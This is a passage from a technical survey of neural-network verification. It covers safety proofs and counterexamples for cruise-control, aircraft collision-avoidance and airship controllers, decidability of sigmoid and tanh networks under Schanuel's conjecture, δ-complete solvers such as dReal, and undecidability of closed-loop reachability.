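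### Cruise control: finding and repairing an unsafe network

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V. They used it to find that the cruise-control network with 256 neurons chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. A simulation that started in one of the unsafe regions ended in a crash after the network made a wrong decision near p = 5 and v = −25.

They then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N³V proved the new network safe except when the gap is at most 0.08 and the speed is between −2 and 0.1. An emergency brake can handle these states.

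Finer approximations did not always save time. Analyzing the original network took 228 seconds without approximating the polynomials, 87 with the coarsest approximation, 300 with a finer one and 139 with the finest. A finer approximation excludes more false counterexamples but creates more linear queries, and N³V's further simplifications can make the bounds worse.

Teuber and colleagues also compared N³V with four tools that follow a network and its environment over a fixed time. On 0.009% of the states N³V had covered, only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car would be safe for 0.1 seconds. The comparison favours N³V because it had a proved envelope to work with, whereas the other tools had to analyse the motion themselves. Verification over a fixed time is still an active field, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a finite time horizon in its problem definition.

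### The aircraft networks

The main test concerned networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns. Each of the tested networks has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons and nine possible advisories. The previous advisory determines which network the system uses.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for this problem in differential dynamic logic, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it. The resulting queries contained up to 112 different conditions. The queries covered relative heights of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second and encounters 6 to 40 seconds away, with the other aircraft in level flight.

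| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Unsafe regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.5 hours | 49,428 | 2 minutes |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.2 hours | 34,658 | 5 minutes |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.1 hours | 5,360 | 58 minutes |
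| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.9 hours | 11,323 | 22 minutes |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.7 hours | 5,259 | 83 minutes |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.5 hours | 7,846 | 32 minutes |

In one counterexample, the system's first advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switched to an advisory to descend at the same rate, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The envelope permits another choice in such a state, so the near collision was avoidable.

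The two safe networks are safe only if the other aircraft flies level. A partial search found counterexamples for both when that aircraft climbs or descends. The analysis also ignored the advisory "clear of conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues had done.

One of the two proofs needed the exact check. For the network used after "do not climb", the linear approximations left candidate counterexamples, and N³V had to show that all of them were false to prove safety. The number of unsafe regions does not indicate how likely a collision is, because the regions differ in size and some states are much more common than others.

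### An airship that never crashed in tests

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. The Zeppelin did not crash in a test of 30,000 time steps, so they expected the network to be safe or nearly so. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space.

Training and testing had both drawn the turbulence uniformly at random, which rarely produces the particular sequences of gusts that caused the failures. The analysis took 4.1 hours and confirmed 72 regions with real counterexamples. The four-second limit on each exact check leaves the method sound but incomplete, since some regions may remain undecided.

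### When the model and the simulator disagree

Every guarantee from VerSAILLE depends on the model of the environment. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to highway driving. In its model, the car in front can change speed, and the controlled car's braking force and reaction time can vary within limits. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where both v and a are unknown. Multiplying through by a removes the division but requires separate cases for the sign of a.

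They found that the simulator used to train the original networks did not match its written specification. The specification defined "brake" as slowing down, but in the simulator it only lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15, so a proof based on the specification would not have applied to it.

Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with a setting that controls acceleration directly. N³V did not prove this network safe either. The analysis took 3.6 hours and led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment.

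An unsafe network can still be used with a monitor that checks its actions. Before each action, software evaluates the monitor formula and replaces any action that violates it with a fallback, such as full braking. All values in the formula are known by then, so the check takes only a few arithmetic operations and no solver. The network then doesn't have to be proved safe, but the system needs a safe fallback action, and interventions may make it drive worse.

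### Obtaining the envelope

VerSAILLE needs a proved envelope before it can analyse a network. Published envelopes exist for cruise control and collision avoidance. For a new system, someone has to model the motion, find an invariant and prove it, which may be harder than training the network. Developers can then reuse the envelope when they retrain the network.

*CESAR* (2023) automates part of this. It takes a model with blanks and fills in the invariant and the conditions under which each action is safe. For example, if a train can accelerate or brake before the end of its track, braking is always permitted, but accelerating is permitted only when enough track remains. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to propose control strategies, which it translates into formal constraints. Bad proposals waste time, but they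 don't affect soundness if a theorem prover checks the final proof.

Sometimes the nonlinear part can stay entirely outside the query. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verify a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. In their model, the concentration after a dose rises and falls according to exponential functions of time. But the peak always occurs at the same time for a given patient, and its height is proportional to the dose. If K is the peak concentration per unit of dose and c the current concentration, it is enough to prove

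c + K·N(c) ≤ C,

where C is the highest safe concentration. K is a constant, so the condition is linear, and Vehicle can pass it to Marabou. The theorem prover Rocq establishes that this condition keeps the concentration safe for any number of doses.

K may be irrational, so the specification needs a rational number that is at least as large. The printed rounding rule has its two cases swapped, which would make K too small and leave a gap in the proof. Swapping them back makes the argument work.

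This approach needs no polynomial solver, but it works only if the dose appears linearly in the formula. In the cruise-control query, the network's output is squared and also multiplied by the gap, so the same separation does not work.

### The number of linear pieces

For a network with N ReLU neurons, Mosaic may have to examine up to 2ᴺ regions. The largest networks in the 2024 study had 270 neurons. Local robustness benchmarks use much larger networks, but each query covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one input, whereas N³V covers the full input range. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier methods for proving safety over unlimited time had not handled more than 30 neurons in similar settings.

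A faster linear verifier would speed up the search for regions but not the exact checks. Mosaic can use any complete linear verifier. If the solver relies on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the running time of the exact checks grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. This is manageable for a controller that receives a few distances and speeds, but if the controller receives a camera image, each check could involve thousands of variables even after Mosaic has replaced the network with an affine function.

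## Sigmoid and tanh networks, exactly and up to a tolerance

Mosaic works because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Sigmoid and tanh are curved on every interval, so networks that use them have no linear pieces to examine one at a time. Their queries contain the exponential function, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide all of them. The problem becomes decidable if the inputs are bounded and the solver may accept conditions that fail by less than a chosen tolerance.

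### The exponential in a sigmoid neuron

The sigmoid function is σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which rises from 0 towards 1 as x increases. Multiplying by the denominator turns y = σ(x) into

y·(1 + eˣ) = eˣ.

This condition contains an exponential and a product of two unknowns, however simple the specification is. Tanh doesn't require separate treatment, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

Isac and colleagues illustrate the translation with a network that computes

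y = 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)).

The query is whether inputs between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 1 and 2. They can, since (0, 1, 0) gives 4σ(−1), or about 1.08. One sigmoid neuron at the end of a network adds little difficulty because σ is increasing, so a bound on its output is equivalent to a bound on its input. With two sigmoid layers, the formula contains nested exponentials.

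The undecidability proof for sine uses the zeros of sine to define the integers, and this step fails for eˣ. As Berarducci and Gallinaro recall, every set of real numbers that a formula with plus, times and eˣ can define is a finite union of intervals and single points, which the integers are not. This rules out one proof of undecidability, but it does not provide an algorithm.

### Schanuel's conjecture

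Macintyre and Wilkie's 1996 proof that real arithmetic with the exponential is decidable assumes a conjecture that Stephen Schanuel made in the 1960s. The version for real numbers starts with numbers r₁, …, rₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals. This means that q₁r₁ + … + qₙrₙ = 0 with rational coefficients is possible only if every coefficient is 0. The conjecture says that among the 2n numbers

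r₁, …, rₙ, e^r₁, …, e^rₙ

there are n that are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients is zero when one inserts them.

The numbers log 2, log 3 and log 5 have exponentials 2, 3 and 5. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, at least three of these six numbers are algebraically independent. They must be the logarithms, because a whole number n is a root of x − n and so cannot belong to an algebraically independent set. An algorithm can then find the sign of a nonzero polynomial p at (log 2, log 3, log 5) by computing the value to more and more digits until it is clearly different from 0. Without the conjecture, the value might be exactly 0, in which case the computation would never end.

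When r₁, …, rₙ are all algebraic (roots of polynomials with rational coefficients), the conjecture is the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem of 1885. Much else is open, including whether e and π are algebraically independent. *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* (Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues) reports that leading number theorists of the 1970s considered the conjecture very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and that little has changed since. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and Their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (Kojelis and Lutz, 2026) still calls it a famous unsolved problem.

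Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm exists whether or not the conjecture is true. It reduces an existential formula to whether an equation p(x₁, …, xₙ, e^x₁, …, e^xₙ) = 0 has a real solution. It then looks for n further equations of the same kind that isolate a single point, and approximates that point with Newton's method. The hard step is to certify that p is exactly 0 at that point and not, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰. As Karimov and colleagues explain, the conjecture guarantees only that this step eventually succeeds. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm may run forever on some formulas, but it never gives a wrong answer.

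Decidability follows from a weaker assumption than Schanuel's conjecture. It is enough to be able to compute, from p and the other equations, a positive number η such that |p| ≤ 1/η at the isolated point implies p = 0. One can then test whether p = 0 there by evaluating p precisely enough to compare it with 1/η. Such an η always exists, but nobody knows how to compute it in general. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that being able to compute it is equivalent to decidability, so Tarski's question could have a positive answer even if Schanuel's conjecture fails.

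Berarducci and Gallinaro's axioms give a simpler algorithm under the same assumption. They describe an ordered field with a function exp that equals 1 at 0 and is its own derivative, and they require every nonempty set that is bounded above and definable by a formula to have a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, every sentence or its negation follows from these axioms, so an algorithm can decide a sentence by listing all proofs until it reaches one of the sentence or of its negation. The real numbers satisfy the axioms whether or not the conjecture is true, so anything the search proves is true of the real numbers.

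### Verifying smooth networks is as hard as Tarski's problem

If real arithmetic with the exponential is decidable, so is the verification of sigmoid and tanh networks, because one can translate every neuron as above. Isac and colleagues also prove a converse for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a logarithmic activation defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). If some algorithm decides every quantifier-free linear query about such networks, then the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

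The proof starts from Macintyre and Wilkie's result that it is enough to decide existential formulas with addition, multiplication and the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). It needs this result because, although Wilkie proved that every formula with eˣ has an existential equivalent, Isac and colleagues know of no method for computing one. The remaining task is to express addition, multiplication and exp(1/(1 + x²)) using only neurons and linear conditions.

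**Logarithm.** For x > 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is ln x. For x between 0 and 1, the query introduces unknown inputs a and b and requires σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then

a = ln x − ln(1 − x), 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x),

so a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = ln x. At x = ½ the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, the logarithm of ½.

**Multiplication.** For positive numbers, c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. Separate cases cover zero and negative numbers.

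The condition y = exp(1/(1 + x²)) is equivalent to (x² + 1) · ln y = 1, which uses only logarithms and products.

Every weight in this construction is a constant, and the specification is linear. But few networks use NLReLU, and the printed proof does not cover networks with only sigmoid and tanh neurons. Isac and colleagues hoped to remove the need for NLReLU.

One can do so with the addition formula for tanh. If tanh(a) = t and tanh(b) = ½, then

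tanh(a + b) = (t + ½)/(1 + t/2) = 2 − 3/(t + 2).

Three tanh neurons and linear conditions therefore define the reciprocal of t + 2, where t + 2 can be any number between 1 and 3. Reciprocals can be used to define squares, because 1/s − 1/(s + 1) is the reciprocal of s² + s, and squares can be used to define products, because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². With rescaling, this works for numbers in any bounded range.

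Bounded ranges are enough, because one can write every unknown as p/q, with p between −1 and 1 and q positive and at most 1, and then clear the denominators. The exponent r = 1/(1 + x²) never exceeds 1, and its exponential can be recovered from the output σ(r) of a sigmoid neuron, since eʳ = σ(r)/(1 − σ(r)). Deciding all queries about sigmoid networks would therefore also answer Tarski's question. The construction needs only one hidden layer and bounded inputs, but its specification relates the inputs to the outputs.

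### One hidden layer

If the specification does not relate inputs to outputs, verifying a network with one hidden layer is decidable without assuming any conjecture. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for sigmoid networks whose inputs lie in a box and whose specification is a polynomial condition on the outputs, though with an awkward restriction on the constants.

Take the neuron h = σ(2x₁ − x₂). With z₁ = e^x₁ and z₂ = e^x₂ as new unknowns, the exponential of 2x₁ − x₂ is z₁²/z₂, and the neuron becomes

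h·(z₂ + z₁²) = z₁².

Substituting zᵢ = e^(xᵢ) removes the inputs from the equation and turns their bounds into bounds on the new unknowns, so 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 becomes 1 ≤ z₁ ≤ e. If the weights are fractions with common denominator d, the substitution is zᵢ = e^(xᵢ/d) instead. The result is a formula of polynomial arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem covers.

The theorem restricts constants such as the e in the last bound by requiring the exponentials of the biases and of the rescaled ends of the box to be rational. Ivanov and colleagues call this restriction mild because tiny changes to the parameters can satisfy it. But e^q is irrational for every nonzero rational q, so no network with a nonzero rational bias satisfies it without such changes.

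The restriction is unnecessary. If the biases and the rescaled ends of the box are fractions with common denominator m, the troublesome constants are all powers of e^(1/m). This number is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Tarski's method eliminates the unknowns and leaves only comparisons between 0 and polynomials in e^(1/m). Any of these polynomials with a nonzero coefficient has a nonzero value, so a close enough approximation determines its sign. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti prove a more general result that covers this case, with a triply exponential bound on the running time, in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*.

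The substitution fails for a specification such as h ≥ x₁, because the result would contain both z₁ and its logarithm. A procedure in the computer algebra system Redlog can handle some of these cases. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti report that it decides formulas built from polynomial conditions on one unknown x and its exponential eˣ. This would cover a network with a single input and no biases.

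A second hidden layer applies the exponential to h, which is already a ratio of exponentials, and no substitution removes both levels of exponentials. Ivanov and colleagues consider the restriction to one hidden layer tolerable because such networks can approximate any continuous function. But a proof about the approximation does not carry over to an existing deep network unless one also bounds the difference between the two.

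### When a final softmax does not matter

Many classifiers consist of ReLU layers followed by softmax, which turns the scores y₁, …, yₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^yᵢ/(e^y₁ + … + e^yₖ).

The softmax probabilities all have the same positive denominator, and the exponential is increasing, so pᵢ > pⱼ exactly when yᵢ > yⱼ. A robustness query depends only on which label has the highest probability, so it can omit the softmax and compare the scores, which keeps it in linear arithmetic.

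The same approach works for a single sigmoid output with a threshold, since σ(y) ≥ 0.9 is equivalent to y ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.197. On a box with rational limits, the largest output of a ReLU network with rational weights is rational. It therefore never equals ln 9, which is irrational, so a close enough approximation of ln 9 gives the right answer.

A threshold on a probability is harder to handle when there are three or more labels. The condition p₁ ≥ 0.9 becomes e^y₁ ≥ 9(e^y₂ + e^y₃ + …), which is not equivalent to a bound on any single difference of scores. The softmax inside a transformer's attention layers also cannot be dropped, because later layers use its exact values, not just their order.

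### Deciding up to a tolerance

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, change what a solver has to determine. They choose a positive rational number δ and define the δ-weakening of a formula, which allows every condition to fail by up to δ. An equation f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) states the rule for inequalities: t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ, and t > 0 becomes t > −δ. Every variable must have a bounded range, which the weakening does not enlarge. The solver gives one of two answers:

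- "unsatisfiable", if the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-satisfiable", if the weakened formula has a solution.

Sometimes both answers are correct, and the solver may then give either. Consider a single neuron σ(x) with x between 0 and 1. Its largest output is σ(1), about 0.7311.

| Query | δ | Weakened query | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) ≥ 0.73 | 0.01 | σ(x) ≥ 0.72 | Only "δ-satisfiable" |
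| σ(x) ≥ 0.75 | 0.01 | σ(x) ≥ 0.74 | Only "unsatisfiable" |
| σ(x) ≥ 0.75 | 0.02 | σ(x) ≥ 0.73 | Either |

In the last row, the solver may return x = 1 as a counterexample although the neuron never reaches 0.75. A smaller δ removes this false alarm. An answer of "unsatisfiable" applies to the original formula, so when a verifier checks the negation of a property, that answer proves the property exactly, and only a reported violation may be false.

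Any δ > 0 makes the problem decidable because testing a finite grid is enough. For σ(x) ≥ 0.75 with x between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, one can test the 101 points 0, 0.01, …, 1. Every x is within 0.005 of a grid point, and the slope of σ is at most ¼, so their outputs differ by at most 0.00125. Suppose σ is computed with an error below 0.001, and a point passes if its computed output is at least 0.745. If the query had a solution, the nearest grid point would pass. Conversely, any point that passes has a true output above 0.744 and satisfies the weakened query. Here no point passes, so the query is unsatisfiable. With five inputs, the same spacing would require more than ten billion points, so practical solvers try to avoid testing every point.

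The argument works for any function that a computer can evaluate to arbitrary precision, including sine. Tolerance alone would not make the problem decidable, since the undecidability proof that Poonen sketches allows for small errors. That proof relies on unbounded variables, which Gao and colleagues exclude.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) prove in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that sentences mixing "for all" and "there exists" are also decidable in this sense, provided all their quantifiers have bounded ranges. If changing the conditions by up to δ does not change whether a sentence is true, their algorithm gives the exact answer.

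The effect of δ depends on how the formula is written. The usual encoding gives every neuron its own equation, and the weakening lets each equation be off by up to δ. If the next layer multiplies a neuron's output by 100, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1. Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-satisfiable" answer is informative even when it is a false alarm, because a system that a tiny disturbance can make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This argument is convincing when the disturbance affects a sensor reading, but less so when it is an arithmetic error inside a neuron, which the real network never makes.

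### dReal and neural Lyapunov functions

The solver dReal implements this approach with interval constraint propagation. It begins with a range for every variable and uses each condition to narrow the ranges. From 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y = σ(x) it derives that y lies between 0.5 and about 0.7311. If the query also requires y ≥ 0.75, no value of y remains, so the query is unsatisfiable. When narrowing stops making progress, dReal splits a range in two and continues with each half. It reports "δ-satisfiable" once the ranges are so small that every condition holds to within δ.

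Control engineers use dReal to check Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at an equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much like an energy. It is 0 at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) train a tanh network to serve as V, together with the controller. They avoid ReLU because the proof needs the derivative of V, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks.

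Training alternates with checking. For two state variables and an equilibrium at the origin, dReal receives the query

x₁² + x₂² ≥ ε ∧ (V(x) ≤ 0 ∨ V′(x) ≥ 0),

where V′ is the rate at which V changes along the system's motion. In one example, V(x) is tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b) and the laws of motion contain sin(x₁), so the query combines tanh, sine and polynomials. If dReal finds a solution, Chang and colleagues add it to the training data and continue. A false alarm does no harm here, since it only adds a training point. If the query is unsatisfiable, the Lyapunov conditions hold at every state in the domain outside the small ball.

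The tolerance makes the condition with ε necessary. Suppose a single variable follows x′ = −x and V(x) = x². Then V′ is −2x², which is negative everywhere except at 0. With δ = 0.001, the weakened condition −2x² ≥ −0.001 holds whenever |x| is below about 0.022, so dReal could always report a violation there. With ε = 0.01, even the weakened query covers only |x| ≥ 0.094, where −2x² is below −0.017, so the false alarm disappears. Chang and colleagues therefore choose δ much smaller than ε.

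Their proof does not cover the inside of the ball, although they consider such small disturbances physically insignificant. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions (2023)* explains the underlying difficulty. When both sides of an inequality are 0 at the origin, the origin satisfies the weakened version of the inequality's negation for every δ. Z3 has no such tolerance, but it supports only polynomial functions.

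*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) avoids the problem by checking a derivative. Suppose x′ = −x + g(x) with g(x) = x³, and again V(x) = x². To show that V decreases, it is enough that 2x·g(x) ≤ x², but both sides are 0 at the origin, which leaves no margin there. By the mean value theorem, this inequality holds if the slope of g is at most ½. The slope is 3x², which is at most 0.48 for |x| ≤ 0.4. This bound leaves a margin everywhere, including at the origin, so the solver can prove stability without excluding a ball around it.

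These systems have few state variables. dReal can run for a very long time on larger formulas, and it ran for 12 hours on the cruise-control queries.

### What the tolerance does to complexity

Once a tolerance is allowed, sigmoid queries are no harder in the worst case than ReLU queries, up to polynomial factors. Gao and colleagues prove that deciding bounded existential formulas up to a tolerance δ is NP-complete when the formulas contain exponentials and trigonometric functions. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the formulas may also contain solutions of differential equations.

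Isac and colleagues cite an earlier NP-completeness result on approximate reachability for networks. The exact question is whether some input gives an output of at least 0, and the approximate version allows an output as low as −ε. Their translation of linear specifications into extra neurons extends the approximate version to every quantifier-free linear specification. The tolerance then applies only to the final output, and they leave open how it relates to a tolerance on every neuron.

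The certificate is an input with a limited number of digits. Rounding a solution changes the output slightly. If each layer magnifies errors by a factor of at most K, L layers magnify them by at most Kᴸ. The number of extra digits needed to offset this is proportional to L, so the certificate stays short.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that the problem is still NP-complete when no layer has more than six neurons. The theorem covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish, ELU and many other activation functions. A function qualifies if it meets three conditions:

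- It is continuous and not a polynomial.
- At some point it has a nonzero slope and is continuously differentiable nearby.
- A computer can evaluate it in polynomial time, and can also compute a bound on its slope over any bounded interval in polynomial time.

This is a promise problem, meaning that an algorithm has to be correct only in two kinds of cases. It must answer "yes" if some permitted input gives an output within δ of the target region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. For example, if the target is an output of at least 0.75 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm must answer "yes" if the network can reach 0.74 and "no" if the network always stays below 0.73. The neuron from the table reaches 0.7311, which lies in the gap, so either answer is allowed.

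A solver of the kind Gao and colleagues describe can decide, with a tolerance of 0.01, whether the output in this example can be at least 0.74. The solver must return "δ-satisfiable" if the output can reach 0.74, and "unsatisfiable" if it always stays below 0.73.

Allowing a tolerance matters because exact verification of sigmoid and tanh networks may be undecidable. The problem is still hard with a tolerance, since verifying ReLU networks of width 4 is already NP-hard and smooth neurons can approximate ReLU to within that tolerance.

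### Enclosing the outputs

Most verifiers for smooth networks compute a region that contains every possible output and check whether it avoids the unsafe values. The tool Verisig does this with differential equations. The function g(t) = σ(t·x) starts at ½ when t = 0, reaches σ(x) when t = 1, and satisfies

g′ = x·g·(1 − g).

The right-hand side is a polynomial. Ivanov and colleagues turn each layer into a set of these differential equations and pass them to Flow*, a program that encloses their solutions.

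One test of Verisig used a network with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The network drives a simulated car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and must first gain momentum on the opposite slope. The starting positions were divided into 13 intervals. For 12 of them, Verisig proved in about three hours altogether that the car reaches the top within 112 steps with a reward of at least 90. The proof failed for the remaining interval, where the property is false because a start at −0.6 earned a reward of only 88.

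Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with an optimizer that replaces each sigmoid with linear pieces. The optimizer was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

Linear bounds are the more common method. A triangle encloses ReLU, and a pair of straight lines can do the same for sigmoid. Between 0 and 2, the graph of σ bends downwards, so it lies above the line through its endpoints and below its tangent at x = 1:

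0.5 + 0.190x ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197x.

The lines are at most 0.047 apart. Bound propagation works as it does for ReLU, by substituting these expressions layer by layer until the output has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. If the bound is too weak, one can split the neuron's range. Using separate lines for 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 reduces the largest distance to 0.012.

In 2024, Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced GenBaB, a version of this branch and bound for general nonlinear functions. It is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN and handles sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU, as well as the products of unknowns that occur in transformers. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. It splits the neuron's range at a precomputed point, not always the midpoint, that makes the new lines fit closely. Some cases are still hard,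 including many of the vision transformer queries in the 2026 competition.

Splitting a ReLU neuron makes it exactly linear on each side, so the search tree is finite, whereas a sigmoid neuron stays curved however often it is split. The search still ends if the property holds with some margin and the splits keep shrinking every neuron's range, because the error in the bounds eventually falls below the margin. If some input violates the property by a positive amount, all sufficiently close inputs violate it too, so testing points in ever smaller boxes will find a violation.

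The search may never end if the largest output equals the limit exactly. Take

y = σ(x) + σ(−x), with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.

This network always outputs 1, so the property y ≤ 1 holds. But a verifier that bounds each neuron by straight lines computes an upper bound on y of 1 plus the distance between the lines. That distance is positive on every interval, so no number of splits proves the property. The identity σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x) proves it in one step. No algebraic method is known to settle every such case, but Schanuel's conjecture, if true, would remove this difficulty.

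Allowing a tolerance makes the search finite. Halving an interval reduces the distance between the lines to about a quarter, so 256 pieces are enough to prove that y ≤ 1.000001. This network has only one input and two neurons. If hundreds of neurons each need several splits, there can be so many combinations that the verifier runs out of time long before an exact tie becomes a concern.

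## Controllers in a loop and inputs of unbounded length

A controller's output changes the state of the car or aircraft it controls, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Without a limit on the number of steps in this loop, verification is undecidable even for ReLU networks with linear constraints. Networks that read texts or graphs of any size raise the same problem.

Let F be the function that maps the state at one step to the state at the next. It combines the network with the system it controls, which engineers call the plant. Whether a bad state can occur after exactly three steps is a single formula:

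∃x₀ ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ (Start(x₀) ∧ x₁ = F(x₀) ∧ x₂ = F(x₁) ∧ x₃ = F(x₂) ∧ Bad(x₃)).

If the plant is linear, this is an existential formula of linear arithmetic that contains the ReLU network three times. Whether a bad state can ever occur is a different kind of question:

bad after 0 steps ∨ bad after 1 step ∨ bad after 2 steps ∨ …

This "or" has infinitely many cases, but a formula must be finite. The number of steps cannot be a variable either, because it determines how many copies of the network the formula contains.

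An algorithm can still check the parts one after another. It eventually finds a violation if there is one but runs forever if the system is safe, so whether the system can reach a bad state is semi-decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* for plants that Büchi automata can describe, including linear maps that switch between several modes, as in models of adaptive cruise control. By Tarski's theorem, the search also works for polynomial plants.

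### A network that executes a program

To prove that no algorithm also halts on every safe system, Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that runs a two-counter machine, the simple kind of program used earlier to prove undecidability with a free predicate. The state consists of the current line number ℓ and the counters c and d. The plant only returns the network's output as the next state.

For each line i, the network computes

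a = ReLU(ReLU(ℓ − i + 1) − 2·ReLU(ℓ − i)),

which is 1 if ℓ = i and 0 at every other whole number. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, the instruction on line i then changes the state as follows:

- "Add 1 to c" replaces c with c + a and ℓ with ℓ + a.
- "Subtract 1 from c" replaces c with ReLU(c − a) and ℓ with ℓ + a.
- "If c = 0, jump to line j" replaces ℓ with ℓ + a + (j − i − 1)·ReLU(a − c).

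The network evaluates all lines in parallel, but only the current line has a = 1, so the others change nothing. Consider this program:

- Line 0: add 1 to c.
- Line 1: if d = 0, jump to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

From (0, 0, 0), the state (ℓ, c, d) goes to (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. It never reaches line 2, because d is always 0. A step-by-step search runs forever without finding a violation.

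An algorithm that could decide whether any given network of this kind reaches the last line would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, which is undecidable. The result holds even for networks with integer weights, a single start state, three inputs and six hidden layers. One hidden layer is also enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs, since it can then compute the six layers one at a time over successive steps.

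The same construction applies to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state after each item. Bollig covers the undecidability of their emptiness problem, whether a given network accepts any sequence. This follows from the counter program if the hidden state is (ℓ, c, d) and the network ignores what it reads and accepts when ℓ is the last line. The network then accepts some long enough sequence if and only if the program halts. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved a related result in the 1990s for networks whose activation function is ReLU cut off at 1.

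### A tape stored in one number

The counters can grow without limit, and two-counter machines are extremely slow compared with ordinary computers, so we can infer little from this construction about what happens when the number of steps is limited. *Iterated Narrow Networks* instead simulates a Turing machine, a program with finitely many states that reads and writes a tape one cell at a time. Its ReLU network has width 4, all four coordinates stay between 0 and 1, and the number of iterations is proportional to the machine's running time.

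Storing the tape as a binary number would not work. The tapes 0111… and 1000… would both give ½, and reading the first bit would require a jump at ½, which a continuous function cannot make. The construction therefore uses base 4 and writes the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A tape that begins 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. If the first bit is 0, the number is at most ½, and if it is 1, the number is at least ¾. Within the gap a continuous function has room to rise from 0 to 1, so two ReLU neurons can read the first bit:

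b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3).

Removing the first bit b from a tape x gives 4x − (2b + 1), and adding a bit b to the front of x gives (x + 2b + 1)/4. For x = 55/64, the first bit is 1 and the rest of the tape is 4·55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4.

The first coordinate holds the part of the tape to the left of the machine's current position, with the nearest cell first. The second holds a few digits for the machine's state, followed by the rest of the tape. The third is working space. To move right, the network removes a bit from the second coordinate and adds the bit that the machine writes to the front of the first. Each of the finitely many combinations of state and bit determines an affine map. The encodings of these combinations are separated by gaps, so a single continuous piecewise linear function can apply the right map to each, and ReLU networks can compute such functions.

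This simulation is exact for valid tapes, but verification queries usually allow a whole box of start states, and almost every number in the box contains the digit 0 or 2. At x = 0.6, for example, the network would read a "bit" of 0.4 and might then reach the accepting state even though the machine accepts no valid tape. Adding an earlier layer to convert every input into a valid tape would not help, because there is a gap between any two valid tapes, so any continuous map from a box to the set of valid tapes is constant.

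The fourth coordinate solves this by flagging invalid inputs. Before the network reads a digit, it computes

e(z) = ReLU(3 − z − ReLU(5 − 2z − ReLU(2 − z + ReLU(1 − z)))), where z = 4x.

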